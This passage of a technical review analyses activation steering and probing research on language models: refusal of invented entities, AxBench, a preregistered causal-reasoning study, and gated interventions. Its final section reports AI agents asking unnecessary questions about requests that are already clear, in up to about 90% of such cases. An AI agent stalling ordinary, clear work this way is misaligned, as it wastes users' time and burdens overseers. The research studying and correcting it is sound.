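To test detection, Galeone and colleagues used 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out questions from layer 5 onward. One attention head did equally well, and one SAE feature was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

Some of this signal may come from spelling, because every name in the set looks invented. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, identified invented entities with 83% accuracy. The same attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This suggests that the head tracks how familiar a name is, which is useful but different from whether the entity exists.

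Most attempts to turn detection into refusals failed. Adding the difference in means made the model refuse less and make up more. Amplifying the SAE feature up to 50 times did not change refusals, and neither did silencing the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups. The detection direction built from output tokens worked better. At a strength of 15, it cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about invented things and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real ones. It therefore prevented roughly two-fifths of the fabrications, although Galeone and colleagues write that the detection direction "barely steers behavior".

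They attribute the limited effect partly to the model's tendency to copy names. When asked about Norlandia, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor" as its next token, and removing the detection signal from the activation barely changed this. But they found that other signals outweigh the detection signal even more for real entities, so the imbalance cannot by itself explain the model's errors on invented ones.

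### A cosine of 0.12

The central measurement is the angle between the detection and refusal directions. The detection direction built from tokens has a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees. The one built from the difference in means has a cosine of −0.06. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.02 or so. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and almost exactly 0.12 in Gemma both before and after instruction tuning. They take this consistency as a sign of a weak but real alignment that arises in pretraining.

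The token lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions promote "I" and both oppose "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. Suppose that the rows for different tokens are otherwise unrelated and equally long. Each token has a weight of 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction, so the two matches and one mismatch give

$$\cos = \frac{\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac14\,(1 + 1 - 1)}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

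The overlap between the lists could therefore produce nearly all of the 0.12. Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, so this artifact would recur across models with different vocabularies, although they argue that an artifact of token choice would not.

### Rotating toward refusal

To combine the two directions, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction toward refusal by an angle $\theta$:

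$$d(\theta) = \cos\theta \; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta \; d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$$

Here $d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. They tried six angles on 20 invented and 20 real entities, chose 15 degrees, and tested it on 115 harder questions.

| Questions | Desired reply | No steering | 15° rotation, strength 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
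| 30 with obviously invented names | Refusal | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | Refusal | 13% | 60% |
| 25 easy and real | Correct answer | 100% | 100% |
| 20 obscure but real | Correct answer | 100% | 95% |
| 10 real but invented-sounding | Correct answer | 60% | 60% |

Steering caused one false refusal among the 55 real questions, or 1.8%. With so few questions, the true rate could be nearly 10%. At a steering strength of 10, there were no false refusals, but the refusal rates for invented entities were only 57% and 33%.

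This is a substantial gain, but the rotation may not be responsible for it. On the harder questions, Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction only with no steering. At 15 degrees, the rotated direction is still mostly the detection direction, with a weight of 0.97. In the earlier trial, the model refused 17 of 20 invented entities with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. Running the unrotated direction on all 115 questions would have shown whether the rotation mattered.

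### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues considered treating a small cosine as a warning that steering would fail, but rejected the idea, mainly because a behavior has no single detection direction. Their token-based direction and their difference in means both detect invented entities almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them is only 0.11.

The two-number model from the first section shows why this happens. In that model, any detector whose weights have a positive sum is perfect, so a perfect detector can lie at any angle below 135 degrees from $b$, the number that the output depends on. Detectors can vary much more in real models. The activations for 100 questions span at most 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so a researcher could change a detector along the other 2,204 without altering its score on any question. Its angle to the refusal direction therefore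 depends heavily on how it was built.

Code fences give the same result. The difference in means between fenced and clean runs is nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes the fences, even though this behavior is easy to steer. The cosine in the format case is 1 only when a single vector serves as both directions. The angle also doesn't determine what a model does without steering. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has a cosine of 0.20 and refuses every invented entity by default.

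The steering directions did differ in how well they worked as detectors. The format direction detected fences with an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This difference suggests a plausible hypothesis, but it comes from two behaviors, and testing it on a third behavior requires a direction that already steers it.

### Comparing directions at equal side effect

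A direction can seem to steer better simply because it disturbs the model more. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* controls for this by comparing directions at strengths that change the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The directions form a family between a good detector and the difference in means $\Delta\mu$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

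Here $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a detector that discounts noisy coordinates, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means.

For example, suppose the means of two groups differ by 3 on one coordinate, with a within-group variance of 9, and by 1 on another, with a within-group variance of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, the detector's weights are 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 1/0.1 = 10. It relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, although the groups differ more on the first. The angle between this detector and the difference in means is about 70 degrees, so ordinary differences in noise can produce a wide angle.

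The researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six cases, the best detector was closer to the small-$\lambda$ end than the best steering direction was, and the same held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. Steering with the detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means for truthfulness, but worked about as well for sentiment.

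In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason not to add a probe's weights directly to an activation. They call this a "type mismatch", because the weights are a rule for scoring activations and steering needs a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the probability-weighted average of the output rows, adds the probe's weights to that average, and then finds an activation that would produce the new average. They prove that, among all edits reaching a given probe score, this one changes the model's output probabilities least. In one example, ordinary steering toward third-person verbs also made the unrelated word "to" more likely, while dual steering mostly moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The proof covers only activations that the model converts directly into output probabilities,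 so it doesn't apply to steering in the middle layers.

The equal-side-effect study also tried to make models admit ignorance on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The researchers steered each model along the difference in mean activations between questions it could not answer and those it could. They called a wrong answer confident if the model repeated it in at least four of five further attempts, and uncertain if the model rarely repeated it. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points.

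| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Steering made the models withhold many uncertain answers but few confident errors. Steering only on questions that a probe flagged reduced the loss of correct answers in LLaMA from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors.

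### Predicting what can be steered

Other researchers have looked for measurements that predict steering better than an angle does. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies the model's output matrix to the activation at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. The layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this ranks the right answer first. Across 24 tasks with two possible answers each, a task's highest accessibility across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model, with how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer.

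A trained probe was much less informative about where steering would work. On Gemma-2-2B, it was over 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. Billa could steer prompts about London toward Paris at layer 22 but not at the middle layer. Billa suggests not steering with a difference in means if accessibility is below 0.05 at every layer, and expecting such steering to work if peak accessibility exceeds 0.1.

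These thresholds are useful for screening, but part of the correlation comes from tasks where accessibility and the steering effect are both close to zero. Among tasks above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. Across five tasks that differed in format and number of answers, it was 0.18 and not significant. Some individual predictions were also clearly wrong. A task about odd and even numbers had an accessibility of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by 0.003. A gender task had an accessibility of 0.50, but the gain was 0.012. Billa attributes this small gain to a starting probability of about 0.4, although that left ample room to increase.

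The main tests also used one-token answers, so both accessibility and steering success depended on how the output matrix scores a single token. This is why the format direction worked so well. Refusing to answer a question about an invented treaty takes a longer reply, so accessibility may be less informative there.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of questions about a chat model's behavior and personality. Steering Llama 2-7B-Chat shifted answers in the intended direction on average, but about a third of individual answers shifted in the opposite direction. Across datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

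Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One was agreement, meaning how closely the difference within each pair of examples pointed along the overall steering vector. The other was separation along that vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two groups' average projections onto the vector, and $s_+^2$ and $s_-^2$ are the variances of those projections. This resembles the signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai, but it counts only variation along the steering vector.

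In datasets where steering worked poorly, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, but a direction chosen for classification separated them completely. This is weak evidence that decoding can succeed where control fails, because Braun fitted and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations. In the model's 4,096 dimensions, some direction can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

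Braun also built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Many directions can therefore steer a behavior, just as many can detect it, which is another reason not to rely on the angle between a single steering direction and a single detecting direction.

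### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the steering benchmark mentioned earlier, also tests detection, so it allows a large-scale comparison of steering and detection. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma models. For steering, a language model gave each reply three separate grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The table averages over the four layers.

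| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

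The difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied at detection, yet their steering scores differed more than fivefold. For the SAE, choosing features by how well they detected a concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Detection was fairly easy, since counting words reached an AUROC of 0.914.

The lowest steering scores may reflect no useful steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that three models scored 0.159 to 0.169 on 50 AxBench concepts without steering. These models and concepts differ from those behind the lowest scores, but the comparison suggests that the SAEs did no better than no steering and that the probe did worse.

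Later methods score much higher. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) narrowed the gap to prompting in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* by training interventions on preferences between replies. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled SAE features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and features chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA. The low SAE scores were therefore partly due to how features were labeled and chosen, though prompting still did better.

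*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. It reports a score of 1.120 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 1.075 for prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompting baseline and obtained 1.079, so that baseline looks reliable. *Steer Like the LLM* also beat prompting on the smaller Gemma, but its replies were noticeably less relevant to the question. *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports higher scores than prompting.

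Better steering has not always brought better detection. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small module to steer Gemma-2-2B toward each concept. A higher training rate raised the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered detection AUROC from 0.607 to 0.571.

A high AxBench score is also evidence of only a narrow kind of control. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that the benchmark's method of making training examples suits concepts that are easy to insert into a reply, such as a landmark. The method works less well for sycophancy or invented facts, because the model's ordinary reply may already show the behavior. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests steering on wider tasks, including reasoning and tool use. All three models it evaluated followed instructions better with prompting than with any steering method it compared.

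## A preregistered test on a small transformer

When a complete intervention fails, its final score does not show which part failed. The detector may have missed the cases that needed correcting, or the correction may not work. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, separated these explanations by testing each part in turn on a very small model. Xun preregistered the study, writing down the tests, the thresholds and the conclusion for each outcome before collecting the data. Locating passed, but the detector and the steering both failed.

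### An ability the model does not use

The task is to tell a causal effect from a misleading correlation. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients. Patients who take it may then die more often than those who don't, even if the drug saves lives. Someone who only compares the two groups will get the direction of the effect wrong, an error they would avoid by running an experiment that assigns the drug at random.

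For an earlier study, *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) generated artificial "worlds". In the test worlds, a hidden variable pushes X up and Y down, while X itself raises Y. In one of them, X and Y had a correlation of −0.86 in ordinary observations, yet raising X by one unit increased Y by about 0.53. Xun trained an eight-layer transformer with 25.7 million parameters to predict Y after someone sets X to a given value. Its prompts contained four observational records, in which nobody interfered, and two experimental records, in which someone had set X.

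Across 50 test worlds, the model got the direction of the effect right in 18 and wrong in 19, and predicted almost no effect in 13. When Xun removed the observational records from the prompt, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. The model could therefore learn from the experiments, but the observational records suppressed this ability. The second study tested whether editing the activations could restore this ability while the records stayed in the prompt.

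### The release rate

For each world, Xun measured the slope $\Delta$, which is how much the model's predicted Y rises when X rises by one unit. The release rate compares three slopes:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{edited}} - \Delta_{\text{normal}}}{\Delta_{\text{blanked}} - \Delta_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{normal}}$ comes from the ordinary prompt, $\Delta_{\text{blanked}}$ from the same prompt with the observational evidence zeroed out, and $\Delta_{\text{edited}}$ from the ordinary prompt with the activations edited. Suppose the slope is normally −0.2 and rises to +0.3 when Xun blanks the observations. An edit that raises it to +0.2 has a release rate of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

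An edit can have a release rate of 1 and still give the wrong answer. If the true effect in this example were 0.57, that edit would give 0.3. The rate is also unstable when blanking the observations has little effect, because the denominator is close to zero. Xun therefore excluded worlds where the denominator was below 0.05 in absolute value.

### Three failed checks

Xun first tested whether a simpler route might work, and all three checks failed.

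The first check required at least 25 of 50 worlds to have a measurable release rate, but only 11 did. In the other 39, blanking the observations changed the slope by less than 0.05, so there was little suppressed behavior to release.

The second check compared activations from confounded worlds with those from their observational counterparts, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Xun required 0.7 and found 0.061 to 0.068. The requirement was strict, since activations within the same family of worlds averaged only 0.431, but the result was far below that too.

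The third check tested a probe on unfamiliar data. The probe separated families of worlds with an AUROC of 0.962, but its AUROC was only 0.366 on the worst family left out of training. On CLadder, an external benchmark of causal reasoning problems, it was between 0.022 and 0.292. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe ranked most pairs of cases backwards, so a detector built on it would fire on the wrong inputs.

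### The transplant

To locate the suppression, Xun ran the model with the observations blanked, then patched activations from that run into a run on the ordinary prompt, at the positions of the observational records in layers 2 and 3. Of 608 worlds screened, 48 were eligible. In these, the patch's release rate averaged 0.889, above the required 0.5. This was 0.56 higher than the rate from patching the other positions in the same layers, with a confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.73.

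This result passed its preregistered test, but the design made a pass likely. The two prompts differ only in the observational records, so replacing the activations at those positions early in the network gives later layers nearly the same input as blank records would. The test does show that by layer 3 most of the misleading information has not yet moved to other positions, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. In the earlier study, Xun searched for particular attention heads and MLPs that carry the effect, and the best eight together had a release rate of only 0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero.

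The eligible worlds were also only 7.9% of those screened, so the 0.889 describes a selected group. Xun notes that a deployed system could not simply repeat the transplant, because it requires the released counterpart of each suppressed case. In this synthetic task, blanking the records and rerunning the model gives something close to that counterpart, but the rerun already produces the released answer, so there is no need to edit activations. Blanking is also harder to apply to ordinary text, because nobody knows in advance which words to blank.

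### A gate that never fired

Xun next built a gated intervention that could in principle run without supervision. The gate was a linear detector. The steering vector, added at the observational positions, was the difference between the mean activations with blanked observations and those with normal observations.

Xun set the gate's threshold on 40 calibration worlds. The detector raised no false alarms in validation, but it caught only half of the cases it was meant to catch. Each validation split also contained just eight worlds, and zero false alarms in eight worlds is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 30%. Xun's description of the calibration statistics as perfect therefore overstates them.

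In the final test, the gate fired on none of 2,400 outputs from the 50 confounded worlds that the intervention was meant for, so the system gave exactly the same answers there as the unedited model. It wrongly fired on 44 to 47 of 640 outputs from ordinary worlds, or about 7%, although the limit was 2%.

The 2,400 outputs come from only 50 worlds, so they are not all independent failures. Some of those worlds may not have needed this intervention. Xun had trained the detector to flag worlds where blanking the observations raised the slope by more than 0.05. If the final worlds resemble the 50 in the first check, where blanking mattered in only 11, the detector was right not to flag many of them, but it should have flagged the rest.

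This kind of failure is easy to overlook because an intervention that never runs looks safe. The system passed two of Xun's five criteria. It kept the model's sensitivity to the true effect in confounded worlds, and it did little harm in ordinary ones. The first pass was automatic because nothing had changed. Xun at first mistakenly recorded that the steering disturbed the model's behavior without helping, but the records for individual outputs showed that no steering had occurred in the confounded worlds. The answer had the wrong sign in 25 of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, and the steering caused none of these errors.

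### Steering without the gate

The gated test could not show whether the steering vector worked. On the cases that need correcting, the average benefit is a product:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{share on which the gate fires} \times \text{average benefit when it fires}$$

The first factor was zero, so the product would have been zero however good the vector was. Removing the gate sets the first factor to 1, leaving only the second to measure. Xun preregistered a follow-up without the gate, with separate conclusions for a clear success, a clear failure and an intermediate result. The follow-up also computed a new vector for each prompt instead of using a fixed one. It took about nine minutes on one graphics card.

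To score it, Xun fitted a line through the 50 confounded worlds:

$$\text{predicted effect} = a \times \text{true effect} + b$$

A perfect model would have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The intercept $b$ is the effect the model tends to predict when the true effect is zero, and Xun required steering to reduce it to 0.08 or less. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the true effect at which the fitted prediction changes sign.

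| Steering strength | Intercept b | Slope a | Prediction changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.382 | 0.824 | −0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.677 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.572 | −0.46 |

Steering lowered the intercept but left it far from the target. Computing a vector for each prompt gave almost the same result as using a fixed vector. The table also suggests that steering shrank the predictions rather than correcting them. At full strength, the intercept and the slope both fell to about 69% of their original values, as if steering had multiplied every predicted effect by 0.69. That makes predictions smaller but never changes their sign, so the fitted line still gave a negative prediction only when the true effect was below −0.46.

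The individual worlds fit this reading. Steering corrected one answer and made another wrong. The number of wrong signs among the 27 negative worlds fell from 25 to 21. But Xun counted a wrong sign only if the prediction's absolute value was above 0.05, so shrinking the predictions could lower the count without correcting any signs.

Xun concludes that linear steering at this site has a ceiling, but two strengths are too few to show one. If the shrinking continued at the same rate, a strength of about 4 would bring the intercept down to 0.08, but the slope would then be only about 0.17 and the model would hardly respond to the true effect. Xun also steered at only one site, and Billa's results showed that probe accuracy is a poor guide to the best layer for steering. In an exploratory analysis, *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) found that probes on layers 16 to 22 of a Qwen model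 all had an AUROC of about 0.96, while the net number of answers that steering corrected rose from 13 at layer 16 to 46 at layer 20. The steering vectors were also longer at later layers, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the intercept measured

The 0.08 target has a more basic problem. Xun treats the large intercept as a sign that observational evidence is suppressing the model's ability. But the earlier study reported nearly identical figures for the same model on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, with an intercept of 0.386 and the wrong sign on 25 of 27 negative worlds. These appear to be the same worlds. In that study, Xun instead attributed the intercept to the training data, where every effect was positive, so the model had learned to answer that X raises Y whatever the evidence.

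Blanking the observations would not necessarily remove such a habit. A second model, which Xun trained only on experimental records, had an intercept of 0.233. When Xun retrained models on effects of both signs, the intercept on these worlds stayed at about 0.21. The steered model's intercept of 0.264 was therefore already close to those of models trained without the misleading observations or trained on effects of both signs. Perhaps no edit that only cancels the influence of the observations could lower the intercept to 0.08.

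Scoring the transplant in the same way would have helped to settle this, but Xun reports only its release rate, and only for the 48 eligible worlds. Xun thus tested locating and steering by different measures on different cases. The steering clearly failed to correct the model's answers, but the study does not show that it failed to release the ability that the transplant released. Xun claims more broadly that finding a behavior and changing it are separate problems. One tiny model with a vocabulary of 41 tokens can illustrate that claim but cannot show how often researchers can find a behavior in a large language model without being able to change it.

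### Counting how often a gate fires

These doubts affect the gate result less, and similar failures occur in larger models. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a gate called CAST, which steers only when the similarity between an activation and a stored vector crosses a threshold. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on reducing toxic text. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered toxicity from 18.5% to 14.1%, while a common ungated method lowered it to 4.5%. CAST barely changed the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 53.08% to 53.07%. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute both results to the gate not switching the steering on in most cases. Their own gate scales the strength of the steering continuously. Adding it to the ungated method lowered toxicity to 3.5%.

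Thresholds can also fail when the text changes, as with the XSTest probe for unsafe requests. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that the probe fired on 10% of positions in a general collection of text. At that threshold, the probe fired on 3.8% of positions in answers with many numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-alarm rate when harmless inputs change.

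Xun recommends that anyone who uses a gate report how often it fires on the inputs it is meant for. *REACT* (2026), which steers models away from harmful reasoning, also set a minimum standard for each gate before using it. The gate had to catch at least 60% of harmful prompts, with false alarms on at most 5% of benign ones, and one of the five gates failed. Xun's gate caught only half of its targets in calibration, so a similar requirement would have ruled it out before the final test.

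A gate can also fire at a reasonable rate and still choose badly, so its trigger count is not enough to validate it. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to cut redundant self-doubt, and its gate suspends the steering where a probe predicts that doubt will be useful. The gate skipped 27.8% of the possible steering points, and a control skipped 28.2% at random. Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random skipping, which also saved more text (29.5% compared with 20.1%). *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found that a gate did work for agents that ask needless questions.

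### What preregistration adds

*Reproducibility* (2025) noted in October that publication venues in AI research did not require preregistration. The case for it is strong in interpretability, where a researcher can choose among many layers, directions, strengths and measures after seeing which ones work. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when a claim misses a numerical threshold set in advance, it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. Preregistration also makes unwelcome results more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a result opposite to the one its researchers set out to support, and *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports two outcomes that its researchers had written down in advance and hoped not to see.

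One objection to preregistering AI experiments is that they are cheap enough for a researcher to run privately and then "preregister" the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Xun reported pilot results and published hashes of the planning files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if someone alters the file. However, Xun kept the log of these hashes, so readers have to trust its dates. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its own records of this kind are "not a third-party registry".

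A claim fixed in advance can still be inaccurate. Xun wrote a conclusion for each outcome beforehand, and the one for a clear failure was that the whole family of linear edits at this site is bounded. Testing two strengths could not establish a claim that broad. The 0.08 target was also set in advance, and it may have measured the wrong fault.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, preregistered a similar test on five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied mathematical solutions in which the model writes a minus sign where a plus belongs, or the reverse, and then continues correctly. Subtracting a "minus" direction in late layers changed 4% to 93% of the wrong minus signs in new solutions, depending on the model and the kind of problem. The subtraction also spoiled correct minus signs, including 131 of 138 on one task in Llama-3.3-70B,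 so it was not a repair.

The five models met 23 of 29 preregistered criteria. Four of the misses came from Gemma, where the researchers had committed to layers 55 and 58 but later found that 58 and 60 worked better. They scored the criteria on the original layers and recorded the misses, but used layers 58 and 60 for the main results. Without the preregistration, readers could not have known which results came from layers chosen after seeing the data.

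Agarwal and colleagues also correctly predicted that steering would rarely work on Phi-4; it produced changes in about 4% of cases. They describe Phi-4 as the best-localized of the five models because its preference for the wrong sign nearly always peaked in the last quarter of the layers. But the peak only shows at which layers the preference becomes visible. On determinant problems, removing the contribution of the chosen layers reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.19 on the model's scoring scale, while removing random sets of five layers reduced it by 2.70 on average. Phi-4 therefore failed the usual control for locating a behavior, so this result is weak evidence that a correctly located behavior can be impossible to steer.

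## Agents that ask unnecessary questions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Asking the user a question first helps if the request is ambiguous but otherwise wastes time. Agents differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Many questions are about something the user has already said. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the models asked 609 questions, of which 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and 24% were about one the user had left out. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been welcome, since some users had asked to review actions first.

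Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe studied agents' unnecessary questions in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They applied decoding, locating and steering to five small open models, checked for some side effects, and then tried to train the correction into the weights. Their gate worked, whereas Xun's never activated in the cases that needed it.

### Twin prompts and a simulated overseer

Each test gives the agent a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace of three items. The agent must reply in one line, with either an action on one item or a question. The tests come in pairs that have the same request but different items. In one test, only one item fits the request, so the agent should act. In the other, the request is ambiguous, so the agent should ask. A program compares the two prompts and stops the experiment if anything but the list of items differs.

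The experiments require a model that sometimes asks needlessly and sometimes acts directly, because a probe needs examples of both. Only five of the 13 model families that Zavattari and colleagues tried qualified, so any result that holds "in all five families" comes from a selected group. Of the other eight, three asked about every clear request, two almost never asked about ambiguous ones, and three could not follow the reply format. Four of the five qualifying families asked needlessly on roughly 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%.

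The paper's title refers to the idea that each time a human corrects an agent, the correction marks a point where something inside the model went wrong. In the experiments, a fixed rule with access to the right item stands in for the human. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes and agreed with the rule with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

A second program, also using this rule, simulates a supervisor with limited attention. The burden that an agent places on this supervisor is

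$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $W$ is how many the supervisor watches, and $I$ is how many of those require an intervention. In one run of Phi-4, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, so the burden was (61 + 20)/200 = 0.405.

The supervisor watches an episode with probability $1 - t$, where $t$ is its trust in the agent. Trust starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 after each watched episode without a failure, up to 0.95, and drops to 0 after an intervention. A single failure can therefore lead to ten more watched episodes. Unwatched failures do not add to the burden, so the burden depends partly on luck. The total number of failures, watched or not, is a more reliable measure.

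### Near-perfect decoding that shows little

Zavattari and colleagues trained two probes at each layer, using activations at the last token of the prompt. One predicted whether the model would ask a question about a clear request. The other predicted whether the request was ambiguous, and the researchers call its output the model's "belief".

The twins provided a check on the belief probe. At the last token of the request, the model has not yet read the list of items, so its activations are identical for both twins. Better-than-chance probe accuracy at that token would have indicated a programming error.

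The behavior probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 in every family. But on Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier that used only the prompt's words and some facts about the items reached 0.93 to 0.99. The models always output the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the reply, and a good enough description of the prompt could predict it. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that "Decodability is not the finding." The triage study had a similarly high AUROC but lacked this comparison.

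### Flipping the decision

To test whether the decision depends on the probe's direction, Zavattari and colleagues changed the activation along that direction only. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot d)\,d$$

which sets the projection onto $d$ to a chosen value $c$. Suppose the projection averages 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts. The milder edit sets it to 1. The stronger edit moves the same distance again, to −2.

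They used training episodes to choose the edit's layer and strength, then tested the edit once on new episodes in which the model had asked an unnecessary question. The table shows how often the edit made the model favor acting over asking.

| Model | Layer (depth) | Cases | Stronger edit | Milder edit | Random direction, milder edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 (78%) | 74 | 97% | 20% | 0% |
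| Gemma 2 2B | 21 of 26 (81%) | 76 | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 (66%) | 79 | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 (55%) | 81 | 95% | 16% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 22 of 40 (55%) | 24 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

When the edited Qwen model wrote out its full replies, 95% of them acted on the right item.

The random control is weaker than it looks. Along a random direction, the averages for asking and acting are nearly equal, so setting the projection to the acting average hardly moves the activation. Zavattari and colleagues did not test random directions at the stronger setting or record the size of the edits. The control shows that the editing procedure doesn't flip decisions by itself, but an edit as large as the real one, in some other direction, might.

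Comparing layers gives better evidence. On Qwen, the same procedure flipped no decisions at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28, even though the probe could predict the decision at layers well before the edit began to work. The gap between asking and acting may grow with depth, which would make the later edits larger. The effective layer differed so much between model families that a developer would have to find it again for each model.

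The milder edit sets the projection to a value that is typical when the model acts, yet four of the five families usually still favored asking. In those families, the decision must depend on more than this one direction. The stronger edit changes the decision by pushing the projection past its typical value, so it doesn't show how the model ordinarily decides.

### A readable belief with no measured effect

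In four of the five model families, the belief probe suggests that the agent represents a request as clear even when it asks a needless question. The probe's score is negative when it classifies a request as clear. On Qwen, the score averaged −2.22 when the model asked needlessly and −2.65 when it acted. On Phi-4, the averages were much further apart, at −12 and −41, so its needless questions may reflect real uncertainty.

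Zavattari and colleagues then edited activations along the belief direction. Pushing the activations strongly toward "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on Gemma. In episodes where the model had acted, pushing them toward "ambiguous" produced a question in 0 of 13 cases on Qwen and 1 of 12 on Gemma. Those samples are too small to rule out true rates as high as 23% on Qwen and 35% on Gemma. The abstract calls the belief causally inert in four model families, but they tested this in only two.

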